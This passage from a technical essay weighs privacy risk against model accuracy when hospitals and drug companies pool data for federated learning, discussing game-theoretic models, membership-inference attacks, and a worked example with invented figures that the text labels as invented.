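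The first company estimated its utility at 0.18 and the second at 0.07, and Pejó and colleagues call these estimates fairly accurate. But their table of measured gains gives the actual utilities in the opposite order, 0.07 for the first company and 0.21 for the second. If the table is right, the first company expected more than twice the utility it got.

Self-splitting also assumes that the partner's data resemble one's own. Two random halves of South's patients have the same mix of cases, so the simulation can't show what South would gain from East's different patients. It also can't show that East's radiologists label scans differently. Pejó and colleagues found that the estimate was most accurate when the number of ratings times their density was about 100,000, a rule with no obvious equivalent for CT scans.

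*Should We Combine Our Data?* (Haghifam, Patel and colleagues, 2026) addresses the labelling problem with a private test of whether a single classifier can fit two parties' datasets. In one example, a screening clinic has only negative cases and a diagnostic centre only positive ones, so neither could train a useful model alone. The parties exchange randomised messages that keep each party's data differentially private from the other. The test is correct at least 90% of the time when some classifier fits the pooled data perfectly, or when every classifier makes at least t mistakes on it. It has no accuracy guarantee for cases in between.

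The smallest possible t depends on the type of classifier. With a trusted third party, t can be about 1/ε. Without one, a linear classifier needs a much larger t. Suppose two hospitals have 600 records each, with 20 measurements per patient, a million possible patient profiles and ε = 1. Ignoring constant factors, the formula from Haghifam and colleagues gives t ≈ (600² × 20 × 14.5)^(1/3), or about 470. The test could then detect a conflict only if the best classifier was wrong about roughly 470 of the 1,200 patients. Real medical data also rarely allow a perfect fit, so most hospitals would fall in the range where the test gives no guarantee. Even a clear "yes" means only that pooling could work, and it doesn't help the hospitals choose f.

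*Privacy-Preserving Dataset Combination* (2025) mentions other protocols that estimate how well two datasets fit together before the parties commit.

### Testing the game's assumptions

The game's conclusions depend on the privacy loss function, which Pejó and colleagues assumed. They didn't run any attacks to measure it.

**The scale for noise is arbitrary.** Pejó and colleagues say their conversion from ε to p doesn't make noise and withholding comparable, but the equilibrium still depends on it. With p = 1/(2ε + 1), ε = 4 would count as a protection of 0.11 instead of 0.2. Noise would then be worth adding only above C/B = 0.63, and a company with a ratio of 0.5 would stop using it. The optimum of ε = 4 also depends on which levels they tested. They drew straight lines between the measured points, so with a linear privacy loss the best choice always falls on a measured point or an endpoint.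 The next level in their Netflix table is p = 0.4, or ε = 1.5, so the real optimum could be anywhere around ε = 4.

The noise provides very little privacy. At ε = 4, an output can be up to 55 times as likely under one value of a rating as under another. The guarantee also covers only a single rating, and MovieLens users have about 165 ratings each. Across all of a person's ratings, the worst-case ε is about 660, which gives no meaningful protection against membership inference. Because the noise is so weak, it reduces accuracy only slightly.

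Privacy risk may not fall in proportion to the data withheld. With a linear loss, withholding 40% of the data removes 40% of the modeled risk, but in Malpetti and colleagues' gene-expression method, withholding data can increase the risk. The server's attack works when n/d, the ratio of records to genes, is below 1. With 3,000 records and 2,000 genes, n/d is 1.5 and the attack fails. If all three hospitals withhold 40% of their records, 1,800 remain, n/d falls to 0.9, and the server can identify nearly all of the people in those records.

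**A partner's choice can change a company's own risk.** In the game, c depends only on a company's own p, but a partner's data can help hide the company's data. Suppose a partner who contributes everything removes 30% of the other company's risk. The privacy cost of full collaboration then falls from C to 0.7C, and the cutoff for withholding rises from 0.990 to 0.990/0.7, or about 1.41. The choice is still all or nothing, but more companies collaborate. Each company's contribution now also makes it safer for the other to contribute, so a company has more reason to share when its partner shares more. Since neither company counts the protection it gives its partner, both may contribute less than would be best for them together.

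One party's choice of f can also expose another party's patients. Suppose the three hospitals use the gene-expression method with East as the server. If North gives East half of its records and South gives none, East can subtract the records it has. Only 1,350 unknown records remain for 2,000 genes, so East can identify South's patients. South can't prevent this by changing its own f, so the hospitals would have to agree on a common limit on f.

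Research on larger groups supports the same remedy. *Data Sharing with Endogenous Choices over Differential Privacy Levels* (Bassily, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) studies players who decide whether to join a group and how much noise to add to their data before the group computes a shared statistic. Players who choose their own noise level add too much, because they ignore how it worsens everyone else's estimate. When a coordinator sets one noise level for all and players decide only whether to join, the result is within a constant factor of the best possible. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) shows that when each party chooses how many samples to contribute, an equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse than a planned optimum. For the hospitals, this suggests agreeing on one f and letting each hospital accept or decline it.

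### Setting the fraction by measured risk

Parties can also choose the fraction by testing what the model leaks. Malpetti and colleagues advise groups that use their method to keep the ratio of samples to genes (n/d) well above 1 by adding public samples or dropping genes. This rule is easy to apply because the group only needs to know its total number of samples and genes. But it applies to their matrix method, and nobody has shown that a similar threshold exists for neural networks.

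Even with a high n/d, each hospital needs to test the model on its own samples before release, because the risk for two hospitals in the study hardly fell. A hospital that finds too much leakage can block the release and withdraw from the group. The others can then add public data, drop genes and train again, or give up on releasing the model. A hospital can run this test without showing its samples to anyone or trusting anyone else's assessment.

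The test takes place after training, so it can't protect a hospital from what the server has already seen. It also uses the AUROC, which can miss a few highly exposed patients.

Withdrawing can expose a hospital. In *Collaborative Drug Discovery*, Pejo, Remeli and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when one of ten partners leaves. The attacker looked for a chemical compound that only the departing partner had. The attack detected it in 26 of 30 passes over the data before the partner left and in none of the 30 afterwards, so the attacker could infer that the compound almost certainly belonged to that partner. Secure aggregation didn't prevent this, because the attacker compared sums from before and after the departure.

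The gene-expression method probably has the same problem. If a hospital withdraws and the others retrain on the same samples, the server can subtract the new total from the old one and isolate the missing hospital's contribution. In the kidney group with 15% of the public data, that contribution comes from at most about 1,020 samples for 2,000 genes, which is few enough for the attack to work. The remaining hospitals could make the attack harder by choosing new held-out samples before they retrain.

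### How drug companies ranked the risks

Pejo, Remeli and colleagues studied drug companies that want to predict how compounds act on proteins without revealing which compounds they are testing. They listed the information the companies said was confidential and who might attack it, then rated the severity of each risk from 1 to 4 and the feasibility of each attack from 1 to 5. Revealing that a compound was in the training data and revealing an unpublished target both got the maximum severity of 4. Reconstructing part of the shared model got a 3.

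They ran the attacks on public data, which they divided among ten simulated companies with between 256 and 68,359 compounds each. The strongest attack exploits the model's representation of each compound as a list of 32,000 positions, typically with fewer than 70 filled. An empty position produces no gradient. If most of the gradients for all of a compound's filled positions are non-zero, the attacker concludes that the compound was in the batch. This attack was 82% accurate and never missed a compound that was in the batch, so the researchers rated it "easy". An attack on the finished model was 62% accurate, and they rated it "difficult".

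They combined the two into a probability of 1 − (1 − 0.82)(1 − 0.6) = 0.93 that at least one succeeds. This overstates the risk, because the same formula would give two attacks that guess at random, each 50% accurate, a 75% chance of success. Using each attack's membership advantage (0.64 and 0.20) instead gives 0.71. The ranking is still useful because it starts from the harm to the company. A party could use it to choose the privacy weight C, which the game does not specify.

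The researchers reduced the risk without reducing the amount of data. Setting small gradients to zero before sending them worked best. The gradient attack's accuracy fell to 50%, and the model's own accuracy rose from 70.8% to 73.4%. But this defence targets an attack that counts non-zero gradients, so an attacker who adapted might do better. Random dropout of inputs and larger batches also weakened the attack but slightly lowered the model's accuracy.

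Differential privacy reduced accuracy far more. With enough noise for ε = 7.3, the model became useless, even though the researchers trained it on all the data in one place. *Theoretically Unmasking Inference Attacks Against LDP-Protected Clients in Federated Vision Models* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) reports that on CIFAR-10, with one noise method, keeping a dishonest server's attack success below 80% reduced accuracy by at least 20%. So noise can't generally replace withholding data without a large loss of accuracy, although it appeared to in the film experiments.

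### A worked choice for South

Suppose North, East and South train their lymph-node model by federated averaging. East runs the server, which also trains on a pool of records to which each hospital contributes the same fraction f of its data. South is deciding which f to accept. The accuracies and attack results below are invented.

South first sets aside 120 of its 600 patients at random and neither trains on their records nor shares them. It shuffles the other 480 once and always shares records from the top of that list, so if it later raises the fraction, the new records add to those East already has. To estimate roughly how accuracy changes with the fraction shared, South splits its own patients into three artificial hospitals. It gives each a different proportion of patients whose cancer has spread, because random groups would all have about the same mix.

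The hospitals then start with a small f and increase it in stages. At each stage they measure accuracy on held-out patients from all three hospitals. South also runs the attack that East could run on South's updates, using the records East has. It sets the threshold so that the attack wrongly flags one of the 120 held-out patients and counts how many of the kept records the attack identifies.

| f | Model accuracy | Records handed over | Records kept and trained on | Kept records identified | Patients exposed in total |
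|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.0% | 0 | 480 | 10% | 48 |
| 5% | 78.0% | 30 | 450 | 8% | 66 |
| 10% | 80.0% | 60 | 420 | 6% | 85 |
| 20% | 81.2% | 120 | 360 | 6% | 142 |
| 40% | 81.8% | 240 | 240 | 9% | 262 |

South also has to decide how much exposure an extra point of accuracy is worth. If it expects to use the model on 1,000 new patients, each point means ten more correct readings. Suppose South accepts at most one exposed patient per additional correct reading, or ten per point. Going from 0% to 5% exposes 18 more patients for four points, or 4.5 patients per point. Going from 5% to 10% exposes 19 more for two points, or 9.5 per point. Going to 20% exposes 47.5 per point, so South stops at 10%, though it would probably have chosen 20% based on accuracy alone.

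The choice of 10% depends on the fall in risk, from 8% to 6%, for the records South keeps. If South counted only the records it hands over, the step from 5% to 10% would expose 15 patients per point of accuracy gained, and South would stop at 5%. The fall in risk is uncertain. The two estimates have standard errors of about 1.3 and 1.2 points, so their difference has a standard error of about 1.7 points, nearly as large as the difference itself. South should therefore stay at 5% and repeat the test with other random choices of held-out patients among the 570 whose records it hasn't handed over. If the risk still falls, South can move to 10%.

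Before the hospitals release the model, South tests whether an outsider could tell which patients were in the training data. It compares the 480 training patients with the 120 held-out ones, which gives the AUROC a standard error of about 0.03. The hospitals could agree in advance to block the release if the AUROC is above 0.56, two standard errors above the 0.5 expected from guessing. South should also check whether a few training patients have far higher scores than all the held-out ones. If the model fails, the hospitals can retrain it for fewer rounds or with more public scans. Lowering f at that stage wouldn't take back the records East already has.
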